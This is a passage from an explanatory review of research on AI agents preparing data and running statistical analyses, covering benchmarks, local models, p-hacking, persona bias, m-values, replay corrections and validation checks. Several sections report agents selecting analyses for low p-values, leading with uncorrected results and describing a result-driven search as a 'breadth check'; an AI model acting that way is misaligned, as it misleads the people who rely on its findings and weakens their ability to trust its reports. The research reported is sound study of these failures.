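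Sun and colleagues ran three models inside four harnesses. A harness is the software that passes instructions to the model, runs its code and returns the results. These are the average scores out of 100, with partial credit:

| Harness | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | 47.1 | 43.8 | 46.7 |
| DA-Agent | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| Claude Code | 40.9 | 44.3 | 46.6 |
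| Codex | 39.9 | 48.8 | 31.6 |

No combination of model and harness reached 50. A score on a job like this reflects both, and the choice of harness could matter more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 46 in three of the harnesses but only 31.6 in Codex, where it often stopped before producing a solution.

The harness also affects how well an agent handles large files. Smolagents, which keeps data in memory between steps, did best on marketing tasks, many of which had files of about a gigabyte. Agents in the other harnesses often reloaded the file at every step and ran out of time. But rerunning some of the failed tasks with longer time limits did not improve scores much, and some agents continued in unproductive loops.

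### Confidential data on a local computer

Many analysts can't send their data to a commercial model because rules often forbid sharing individual health records or survey answers with outside services. They can instead run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a computer they control.

Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, tested eight language models small enough to run on consumer hardware, though the larger ones needed a high-end graphics card or a computer with plenty of memory. The models wrote and ran code in R, a language common in health and social research, to prepare data from Next Steps, a British study that has surveyed the same people from age 14 to 32. Across 20 tasks, they had to create 102 variables, such as body mass index, education and income, often by combining answers from several survey rounds.

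| Model | Variables created correctly | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 75% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 82% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 60% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 74% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 74% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62% | 53% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% | 38% |

The eighth and smallest model, Gemma 4 E4B, produced no valid output because it could not follow the format the harness required. A category variable counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched the version researchers had prepared, so a "correct" variable could still contain errors.

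These scores are much higher than those on PrepBench or AgenticDataBench, partly because the prompts spelled out the logic for every variable. With short prompts, only 63% of the variables the best model created were correct. Much of that drop came from differences in how missing answers were coded, which the short prompts did not specify. The researchers' own scripts are also public, so a model may have seen some of the solutions in training.

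Tasks with standard definitions, such as body mass index, were easy for most models. Tasks that relied on the survey's own categories were harder, and no model ever got housing tenure fully right.

The weakest models usually created the requested variables but filled them with wrong values. Ministral 3 14B coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, so they looked like real answers, and the script ran without a warning. In the correct data, people in paid work at 19 earned £38.64 less on average at 32 than other people did. In Ministral's version, they earned £10.60 more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Data prepared by Gemma 4 31B gave the same results as the researchers' version in all six of Nixon and colleagues' analyses.

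### Which failures shrink with stronger models

Stronger models reduce broken code more clearly than they reduce other failures. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in ProfiliTable, the share of scripts for multi-step jobs that ran rose from 79% to 97%, but the share of jobs with a fully correct result rose only from 46% to 49%.

Broken code is also the easiest failure to recover from, because the agent gets an error message and can try again. In AgenticDataBench, Kimi K2.5 in Codex had the highest score of all twelve combinations, even though only 60% of its steps ran successfully, compared with 88% or more for the other eleven.

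Better models also produce fewer wrong values when the instructions are complete. On PrepBench's clear requests, accuracy rose from 40% with GPT-4o to 85% with GPT-5.1-Codex. On the survey tasks, where the prompts were also detailed, nearly all the difference between the best and worst models came from how many values they got right, since even Ministral created 95% of the variables.

Wrong joins seem to be more persistent. A join combines rows from two tables that share a value, such as a customer number. If two customers are called Ana Ruiz and have three orders between them, joining orders to customers by name gives six rows, because each order matches both customers. The code runs without errors and every cell holds a real value, but any total is too high. Aligning and merging data was among the three weakest skills across all the agents that Sun and colleagues tested. A language model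 assigned the skill scores, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the weakness fits the finding that models rarely ask how tables should be linked.

Stronger models have improved least at understanding what the user wants. Working from PrepBench's original requests without asking questions, GPT-5.1-Codex solved only about 16 percentage points more jobs than GPT-4o, compared with 46 points more when the requests were clear. The F1 score for clarifying questions rose only from 45% to 51%. Even a stronger model can't resolve some requests without asking. For example, if a list has two registrations for one person, the model can't tell from the data whether the user wants to keep the latest one or the one with the higher fee.

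### Defects in the benchmarks

Some of the failures in tests like these are caused by errors in the test itself. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used leading models of early 2026 to look for contradictions between a benchmark's instructions, reference solutions, scoring scripts and computer set-up. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, they found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Several rounds of human review had missed them.

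In one task, the agent had to analyse ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution used a different file. In another, the agent had to list drugs by SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's structure as a string of characters. The scoring script checked for ordinary drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

Tu and colleagues also checked 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark that experts had already corrected. Together, five models found 83% of the 24 problems the experts had identified, for less than $15. The models also reported other possible problems, but not all of those had been confirmed, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

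Neither benchmark is mainly about data preparation, so the rate of defects may differ in benchmarks that are. Defects at a rate of about one for every eight or nine tasks could change the ranking of models with similar scores, but they would not explain why the best model failed 45% of PrepBench's jobs. Defects can also raise scores. TabClean got credit for removing the zeros from ZIP codes, and a more careful program that kept them would have scored lower.

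## Can a statistical finding be trusted when an agent chose the analysis?

Even with a clean table and working code, an agent has to choose which rows to leave out, how to measure each quantity and which statistical model to fit. Several choices may be reasonable, and they can lead to different findings.

### Reasonable choices, opposite findings

This invented table shows the discounts at four shops and what their customers spend on average:

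| Shop | City | Discount | Average spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chicago | 0% | $40 |
| B | Chicago | 10% | $50 |
| C | Boston | 20% | $20 |
| D | Boston | 30% | $30 |

A straight line fitted to all four shops shows spending falling by $0.60 for each extra percentage point of discount. If the analyst compares only shops in the same city, spending rises by $1 per point. The second method is better if people in Chicago have more money, but it leaves out the differences between the cities, which make up four fifths of the variation in discounts. Dropping shop A because it has only just opened would also change the first estimate, from −$0.60 to −$1.

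Human experts also disagree in this way. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describe a 2018 experiment in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In a later experiment of the same kind, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes, and their estimates varied widely.

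Agents can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when told to. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms and the other to find no link, and told both to use defensible methods. The first agent reported a p-value of 0.0006 and the second 0.855.

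These findings conflict less than the p-values suggest. The first agent estimated a change of −0.045 points on a depression questionnaire for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D. The second agent's 95% interval, −0.050 to 0.060, included that estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small link, but it didn't rule one out.

### The arithmetic of search

A null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect or relationship. When it is true, a valid test at the 5% level still gives a significant result 5% of the time. For 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one false positive is

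$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

or 64%. With five tests it is 23%, and with 100 it is 99%.

An agent can easily run many statistical tests. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a data set about the behaviour of 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. Claude Code compared every pair of columns and first reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (ρ = −0.23, p = 0.019). Ten unrelated columns, for example, would make 45 pairs, and the smallest of 45 independent p-values would be 0.015 or lower half the time. The finding about education could still be true, but a p-value of 0.019 is weak evidence when it is the best result of such a search.

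P-hacking means selecting an analysis because it gives a low p-value. Different versions of one analysis overlap, so trying 20 of them raises the risk of a false positive less than running 20 independent tests would. But even a single test gives an unreliable p-value if the agent chose it because it looked the most promising in the data.

### Agents with a point of view

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an agent's stated beliefs affect its findings. They chose four disputed questions:

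- whether immigration affects support for welfare
- whether coffee affects health
- whether social media affects teenagers' mental health
- whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

For each question, they wrote short descriptions of two scientists with opposing beliefs (personas) and gave each persona to 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, then picked one of the 100 to report. The prompts told the agents to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for a particular result.

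On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned towards their assigned beliefs. For immigration, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human teams from the earlier experiment whose members had stated their views. Each estimate measured how much welfare support changed with a one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. Among people, the two camps' estimates differed by 2.8 percentage points. Among agents, the gap was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. It was still 0.8 points when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any real link with welfare support.

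The two groups of agents got almost identical results in the first round, then diverged as they chose what to try next. When a simple model gave a negative estimate, an anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and changed the model. The choice of immigration measure had the largest effect. Analyses that used the share of residents born abroad mostly gave negative results, while those that used recent migration gave positive results more often. Pro-immigration agents used recent migration more often. Agents also tended to report a final analysis that fit their persona's view better than their average analysis did.

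An AI reviewer running GPT-5.4 found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics judged each report in a sample of 40, and a majority of them passed 31 (78%). However, another agent had already repaired faults in the analyses, and the human reviewers often disagreed with one another. Both kinds of reviewer also saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 the agent had rejected, so they could not detect the selection.

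The experiment shows that two agents can reach opposing conclusions by methods that reviewers accept. It is weaker evidence about everyday use because the prompts required 100 varied analyses. They also included a note that the choice of control variables could change the sign of the result and an instruction for agents to recall their perspective at the start of each round.

### Beliefs and instructions

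Bertran and colleagues separated an agent's beliefs from its instructions. They used the data on referees, an experiment on whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys on television news and political views. For each question, they fixed the quantity that agents had to estimate. Four models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) analysed the data under five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one described it as plausible. The other two told the agent to search for supporting results, and the stronger of these also told it to hide that aim.

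Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the full records of 4,946 runs and passed 67% of them. Even among the runs that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the sceptical instructions and the most aggressive ones. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference. The audit rejected more than half of the runs that were told to search, compared with 21 to 23% of the others. These rejections narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

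An instruction can also change an agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex 20 times each on the immigration question. Giving the agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. When the researchers told them to select results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates stayed almost the same, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, mostly because it left out the rule for turning a set of estimates into a conclusion.

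The effect of personas may already have faded. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated the immigration test from Miao and colleagues with a corrected version of the data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. These results were close to the original. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect that matched its persona.

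Resisting a persona does not make an agent's p-values reliable, however. Gunsilius and colleagues also simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on anything. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study, and these are the shares of data sets on which the agents reported a p-value of 0.05 or less:

| Model | Significant finding reported |
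|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

A single test chosen in advance would give a false positive about 5% of the time. The data had nine outcomes, each measured twice, and 18 independent tests would give at least one false positive 60% of the time. Three of the language models exceeded that rate because they could also vary the group of participants and the statistical model. They were asked for an exploratory finding, so searching was reasonable. The p-values are misleading only if someone assumes the agent planned the test in advance.

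### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value (short for multiverse value) as a measure of how unusual a result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. A p-value describes what would happen with new data and the same analysis. The m-value keeps the data and varies the analysis. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random,

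$$m(t)=2\min\{\Pr(T\le t),\ \Pr(T\ge t)\}$$

The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction. Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so the researchers estimate the probabilities from a sample. They call the procedure Agentic Bootstrap:

1. Agents with opposing and neutral personas run many analyses, and a program records all of them. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000.
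2. An AI reviewer removes those with major errors, which left 4,392.
3. The program finds the share of results at least as low as the reported one and the share at least as high, then doubles the smaller share.

One human team reported a strongly negative effect, with a z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −12.2. Only about 1.5% of the sampled analyses gave a result that low, so its m-value was 0.03. The middle 95% of the sampled z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, which includes significant effects in both directions. The corresponding range of effect sizes was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. For this question, the choice of analysis therefore created more uncertainty than the limited number of survey respondents did.

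Of 897 analyses by the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if people chose analyses as the agents did. Among statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and an unusual method can give an unusual result without selective reporting.

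The m-value also depends on which model and personas are used for the sampling. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make a very negative result look ordinary, even though the data and the analysis behind it hadn't changed. When they repeated the sampling with GPT-5.4, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 m-value threshold, which is reassuring about the choice of model but not about the choice of personas. An m-value also can't identify the correct analysis. A result may be rare because only a few analysts handled some problem in the data properly.

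### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues take a different approach, which keeps the prompt fixed and varies the data. If an agent chose an analysis for its low p-value, it should choose that analysis less often on data where the p-value is higher. Nobody can wipe a human analyst's memory and repeat the experiment, but an agent can start afresh as often as needed. The method has five steps:

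1. The agent analyses the full data and reports one analysis with a p-value, *p*.
2. A program draws many random subsamples of the data. No row appears twice in a subsample, since duplicates might change how the agent behaves.
3. The program runs the agent's original code on every subsample and sorts them into two groups, favourable (a p-value of *p* or lower) and unfavourable (higher than *p*).
4. A fresh copy of the agent receives the original prompt and one subsample, and chooses its own analysis. It then compares that choice with the original. This happens many times in each group.
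5. The program uses the share of matching choices in the favourable group, *a*₁, and in the unfavourable group, *a*₀, to correct the p-value:

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_0}$$

If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the p-value, *a*₁ and *a*₀ are equal and *p* stays the same. The more the agent favours the analysis when it looks significant, the higher the corrected value.

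One application used data from a famous 1994 study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The researchers asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding about New Jersey's increase in the minimum wage. It reported that the increase had raised employment by about three full-time jobs per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252. On replay, it chose the same analysis for 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the unfavourable ones. The correction gives

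$$\frac{0.0252\times0.126}{0.0252\times0.126+0.9748\times0.072}\approx0.043$$

The corrected value is still below 0.05, but its upper confidence bound, which accounts for the limited number of replays, is 0.052. The finding is therefore no longer significant under the researchers' stricter test, which uses that bound.

To check the method, they used data for which they knew the answer. Some came from the simulated trials and some from three published economics studies, in which they had randomly reassigned the treatment or invented one. These are the percentages of data sets with a significant result for GPT-6-Luna:

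| Data | Agent's own p-value | After correction | Test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98 | 5.1 | about 5 |
| Real studies, no effect | 97 | 5.9 | about 5 |
| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 100 | 49.5 | 78.8 |
| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 100 | 87.9 | 99.0 |

The correction removed nearly all the excess false positives, but the corrected analysis missed half of the smaller real effects, compared with about a fifth for a test chosen in advance.

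The method also needs many replays, at least 240 for each finding in these checks. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials without an effect, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the method could not estimate a correction and treated the finding as not significant. The theory assumes that the agent selects analyses similarly on small subsamples and on the full data, and that it reports its own choices accurately. The checks used subsamples of about 10% of the data, but the minimum wage application used 37%, where the theory is less secure. The correction also covers only the agent's choices, so it misses a person's decision to rewrite the prompt after reading the first result.

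### Refusal and selection

The same request can produce very different behaviour. On the minimum wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most compelling result, explaining that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". On replay, it chose its analysis about equally often whether or not the p-value was favourable. Disguising the data made almost no difference, so Claude probably didn't behave well just because it recognised the data, although it mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its logs.

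GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding for all 34 versions of a workplace wellness study in which the researchers had randomly reassigned the treatment. Both the model and the setting differed from those in Sonnet 5.5's refusal, so comparing the two results can't separate the effects of model and setting. The simulated trials are more informative because they also used Sonnet 5.5, which reported significant findings on 74% of the data sets, so its refusal in one analysis doesn't guarantee that it will refuse in another.

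An agent's description of its own search is not reliable either. In another test, GPT-6-Luna worked for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank. It tried six measures of support for welfare, found a negative link with immigration for all six and led with the clearest. In its log, it described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". On replay, it chose the same analysis for 15.8% of the favourable subsamples and 6.4% of the others, and the p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030. Although the agent had selected the result for its significance, the result was ordinary among possible analyses. Its m-value was 0.23, and other agents often found negative links too.

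Agents sometimes try to correct for having tried many analyses. On the minimum wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and applied a standard correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay method gave 0.053. The agent's count depended largely on chance. On subsamples it ranged from 6 to 194, and with six tests the same correction would have given about 0.16. In the simulated trials, three of the four models corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the report. But the opening of the report gave the corrected p-value for only 7 to 25% of significant findings, depending on the model, so many readers would have seen only the lower, uncorrected value.

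Better technique won't necessarily solve this. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes the ability to find the truth from the discipline to let only the evidence shape a conclusion. For example, an AI reviewer judged 98.5% of GPT-6-Luna's minimum wage analyses methodologically sound, yet the agent was more likely to choose an employment measure when that measure gave the lowest p-value.

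### A complete log and a cheap search

The main argument for using agents is that they can make this selection visible. Human researchers rarely record every analysis they try and discard, but software can save an agent's code, results and stated reasons at each step. Miao and colleagues sampled the analyses for the immigration question for about $100, whereas the original experiment needed dozens of research teams.

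Other people can also check a finding by rerunning the analysis. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the referee experiment and let them decide whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, so the unstated choices had mattered little. Saved code is much better than a written description for exact checks. Alizadeh and colleagues had two agents reproduce 72 published coefficients. Given the original code, both agents matched every coefficient, apart from a misprint in the published table. Claude Code exactly matched fewer than 1% when it had the methods and results but no code.

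The same low cost is also the basis of the case against agents. One run in the experiment by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Someone could run 20 agents for about $34, keep the most convenient report and delete the rest. The remaining log would be a complete and accurate record of its own run, but it would contain no trace of the other 19. The direction of a result is also fairly predictable from the method. Given one positive and one negative analysis of the immigration data, a program with only descriptions of the methods correctly identified which was which about 92% of the time. Such a program would help an auditor find convenient choices, but it would also help a user find a method that gives the desired answer.

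Adding agents does not necessarily produce agreement. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI peer review did not remove the differences between agents' findings. When the agents did converge, they seem to have done so by imitating examples of good work rather than evaluating the methods.

Fa and Culjak object more broadly that when an agent reanalyses a fixed data set, each new model can add another plausible explanation, and only new measurements can rule some of these out. When an agent writes software, by contrast, each failed test rules out a wrong program. They suggest treating an agent's findings as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. That standard is too strict for questions on which no experiment is possible, such as the effect of immigration on a whole country. For those questions, other people need the data and the exact prompt as well as the log, so that they can run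 the analyses that the first user didn't report.

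## Which checks make model-prepared data reliable enough to use?

Sharing an agent's code and prompts lets other people rerun its analysis, but if the prepared data are wrong, they will all repeat the same mistake. An error at any step of the preparation can reach the final table, and the chance of a perfect result falls with the number of steps, as it does with the number of cells a model has to read. For ten independent steps that are each right 95% of the time, it is

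$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

so the job would go wrong about four times in ten, even though each step looks reliable.

### When errors are not independent

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls independent errors the textbook picture. Real errors often depend on one another. Suppose ten steps process 1,000 rows and each step damages 50 of them. If each step damages rows at random, about 599 rows stay intact. If every step damages the same 50 rows, 950 stay intact, and if no two steps damage the same row, only 500 do. Overlap is likely when the same oddity, such as an unusual date format, causes errors at several steps. More rows then stay intact than if errors were independent, but the damaged ones may all belong to one kind of record.

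Errors in early steps also carry over into later ones. *SINT-Flow* (Korini, 2026) used GPT-5.2 in a chain of steps that combined the schemas of several tables into one. Earlier steps caused 71% of the errors in the final column mappings. Having the model review its column matches early on raised the F1 score of a later step from 0.75 to 0.85. But the review rejected more correct matches as the number of tables grew, which was the main reason the final F1 fell from 0.83 with 25 tables to 0.69 with 100.

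Adding steps can either improve or worsen results. Korini's chain scored 0.84, about ten points better than a single prompt. But *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) found that one direct pass generally did best when models copied results from crop research papers. A system of several agents produced fifteen records for a paper that contained two.

An agent's mistakes can make later ones more likely, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. If each step is right 95% of the time when all the earlier ones were, self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a perfect ten-step run, which is about 60%, but it adds errors to the runs that fail.

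A model's results can vary between runs, even with randomness set close to zero. In Korini's repeated runs at that setting, F1 scores had a standard deviation of 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for the smaller Qwen3.6 27B. Saving a cleaning program and reusing it avoids this variation, but someone still has to check what the program does.

### Checking a sample by hand

The simplest check is to draw cells at random and compare each one with its source. Suppose 300 cells contain no error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

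$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

or just under 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the same formula for side effects that no patient in a small trial has had. A good approximation is 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, an analyst would need about 3,000 clean cells. If the sample does contain an error and someone fixes the cause, the next check needs a new sample, because the old one no longer shows how common other errors are.

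This limit applies to the whole table, so the error rate in a small group of rows can be much higher. For example, if a table has 100,000 addresses and a program wrongly strips the leading zeros from the ZIP codes of all 200 in Puerto Rico, the error rate is 0.2% when every other ZIP code is right. A random sample of 300 would have a 55% chance of including none of the errors. The analyst would then correctly conclude that the overall rate is below 1%, but would not know that every Puerto Rican ZIP code is wrong.

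*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a real case in which a language model extracted facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. An auditing program that learned where the errors were concentrated needed fewer human checks to show that the model fell short of a set standard.

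The rule of three also applies to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. Fifteen clean cells from one group show only that its error rate is probably below about 18%. An analyst who needs to show that every region's error rate is probably below 1% therefore needs 300 clean cells from each.

However, sampling small groups more heavily makes the overall estimate less precise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) divided GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by the model's stated confidence and used 200 human labels to estimate its accuracy, which was 80.5%. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each confidence level got labels in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when every level got the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points,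 so proportional sampling by confidence level reduced the error only a little.

Missed cases are particularly hard to find. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a set of postings in which 13% had the feature of interest and a language model missed 55% of those. The missed cases caused all the bias in the final estimate in this application, yet a random check of 250 postings would contain only about 18 of them. Checking only the postings the model had flagged would find none.

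A hand-checked sample can also correct a total or an average. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's label and *y* the human one, the corrected average over *N* records with *n* checked at random is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in\text{sample}}(y_j-\hat{y}_j)$$

Suppose a model labels 12% of all customer comments as complaints. In the checked sample, the model labels 11% as complaints and people label 15%. Adding the 4-point difference to 12% gives an estimate of 16%. This corrects the overall percentage but doesn't change the individual labels.

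### Rules, extremes and final results

Some errors can be found without comparing the data to a source. For example, an order can't arrive before the customer places it, and a region's quarterly sales should add up to its annual total.

In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of rule on crystal measurements that GPT-4o had extracted from scientific papers. Their software accepted 414 of 816 values and held back or rejected the rest. They then compared 112 accepted values from three papers with a hand-made reference and found 30 defective. Simple rules, mostly about which values a crystal's symmetry allows, caught 21 of the 30. In an earlier run, nearly half of the wrong entries were correct numbers stored in the wrong place, such as under the wrong measurement condition, so checking whether each number appears in the paper would not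 have caught them.

In a separate test with artificial errors, 89% of the twenty largest values were wrong before cleaning. A lost decimal point or a wrong unit can make a number many times too large and push it to the top of a ranking. Anyone using a table to find the biggest customers or the most expensive contracts should therefore check the top of the list by hand, as well as a random sample.

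The damage also depends on the analysis the data is used for. In the British survey data that Nixon and colleagues used, mistakes by the weakest working model, Ministral 3 14B, in the column for sex barely changed the estimated difference in body mass index between men and women (−0.66 instead of −0.68). Its mistakes in the income column raised the estimated income gap between White and Black African participants from £54 to £165. Only the larger gap was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the errors had created a spurious relationship.

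Preparing part of the data by hand and comparing the final results with those from the model's version would help reveal errors in the model's version. Hand-prepared data can be wrong too. Nixon and colleagues cite a study that found coding errors in a quarter of the economics and political science papers it assessed. For confidential data, this comparison may have to stay inside a secure environment.

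### Asking a second model

Having another model check the first one costs less than paying a person, but it helps only if the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether the same statements were true. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false statements, and their errors correlate at ρ, the share that both accept is

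$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models wrongly accepted 10% and 5% of false statements and their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5% of those statements. At a correlation of 0.25, the level Gorbett and colleagues found between the answers of open models, both would accept 2.1%. If the second model made only mistakes that the first also made, both would accept 5%.

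More models bring a smaller benefit than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.39}\approx2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Voting cannot correct these errors because no model gave the right answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) also found this limit among leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

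A simple extra test is to ask the model about a statement and its opposite. If it accepts both "East sold more than South" and "East sold less than South", at least one answer is wrong. But a model that consistently reverses the two regions would pass, so querying the actual figures is better where possible.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model

Another option is a model cascade, in which a cheap model processes every record and a stronger one handles only those the cheap model is unsure about. This matters for tasks that require reading, such as sorting customer comments. Several commercial databases, including Snowflake and Databricks, now let users call a language model from a query. Systems for this kind of work typically call the model separately for each document, according to *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (2026).

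The difficulty is deciding how sure is sure enough. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, introduced a method called BARGAIN that sets the threshold from the data. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the stronger model, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. The main version works like this:

1. The cheap model answers every record, and the program takes a confidence score from the probabilities of its output.
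2. The program picks about 20 possible thresholds, spaced so that each step down adds the same number of records.
3. Starting with the highest threshold, it draws random records above it and asks the stronger model for its answers.
4. After each answer, it tests whether there is enough evidence that the two models agree on at least 90% of the records above the threshold. If so, it moves down to the next one.
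5. When the evidence remains too close to the target after a minimum number of samples, it stops and returns to the last threshold that passed.
6. The cheap model's answers stand above that threshold, and the stronger model answers everything else.

The test in the fourth step works like a series of fair bets. In a simplified version, a score starts at 1. Each agreement multiplies it by 1.1 and each disagreement by 0.1. If the true agreement rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

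$$0.9\times1.1+0.1\times0.1=1$$

so the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 10 is then at most one in ten, however often the program looks. The program accepts the threshold when the score gets there, which takes at least 25 agreements. BARGAIN adjusts the multipliers to the answers it has already seen.

Running up to 20 tests does not add to the risk, because the program stops at the first failure. It can end up with a threshold that is too low only if it first wrongly passes the highest threshold that misses the target, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

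The guarantee covers only agreement with the stronger model, so the answers can still be wrong. If the stronger model is right on 95% of records and the combined answers match it on 90%, the combined answers could be right on only 85%. The guarantee also assumes that the program samples at random from the file it is processing, so a new file with different contents needs a new threshold. The guarantee holds even if the cheap model's confidence scores are inaccurate, but poor scores reduce the savings.

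Zeighami and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the cheap model and GPT-4o as the stronger one, both long out of date. These are the shares of GPT-4o calls that each method avoided with a 90% target, on four collections of about 1,000 texts:

| Collection | SUPG, an earlier method | BARGAIN, one threshold | BARGAIN, a threshold for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 3% | 42% | 37% |
| Court opinions | 24% | 48% | 59% |
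| Film scripts | 2% | 0% | 11% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 4% | 48% | 43% |

On four older data sets that used other kinds of model, BARGAIN avoided 65 to 99.9% of the calls to the expensive model. It saves a smaller share of the money because the cheap model still has to process every item. If the cheap model costs one fifteenth as much as GPT-4o, the best result for court opinions would cut the bill by about half, while using a single threshold for film scripts would raise it by about 7%.

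Reliability is harder to guarantee for rare cases, such as duplicate records. Zeighami and colleagues prove that when a file has few true positives, any method that samples high-scoring records more often will have low precision if it guarantees high recall on every possible data set. They offer a weaker guarantee that excludes positives in parts of the file where positives are very sparse.

### Fixed calculations in Meta's A/B tests

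In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta staff with these tests. The language model selects which procedures to run and in what order, but fixed code calculates every number in a report's tables and figures.

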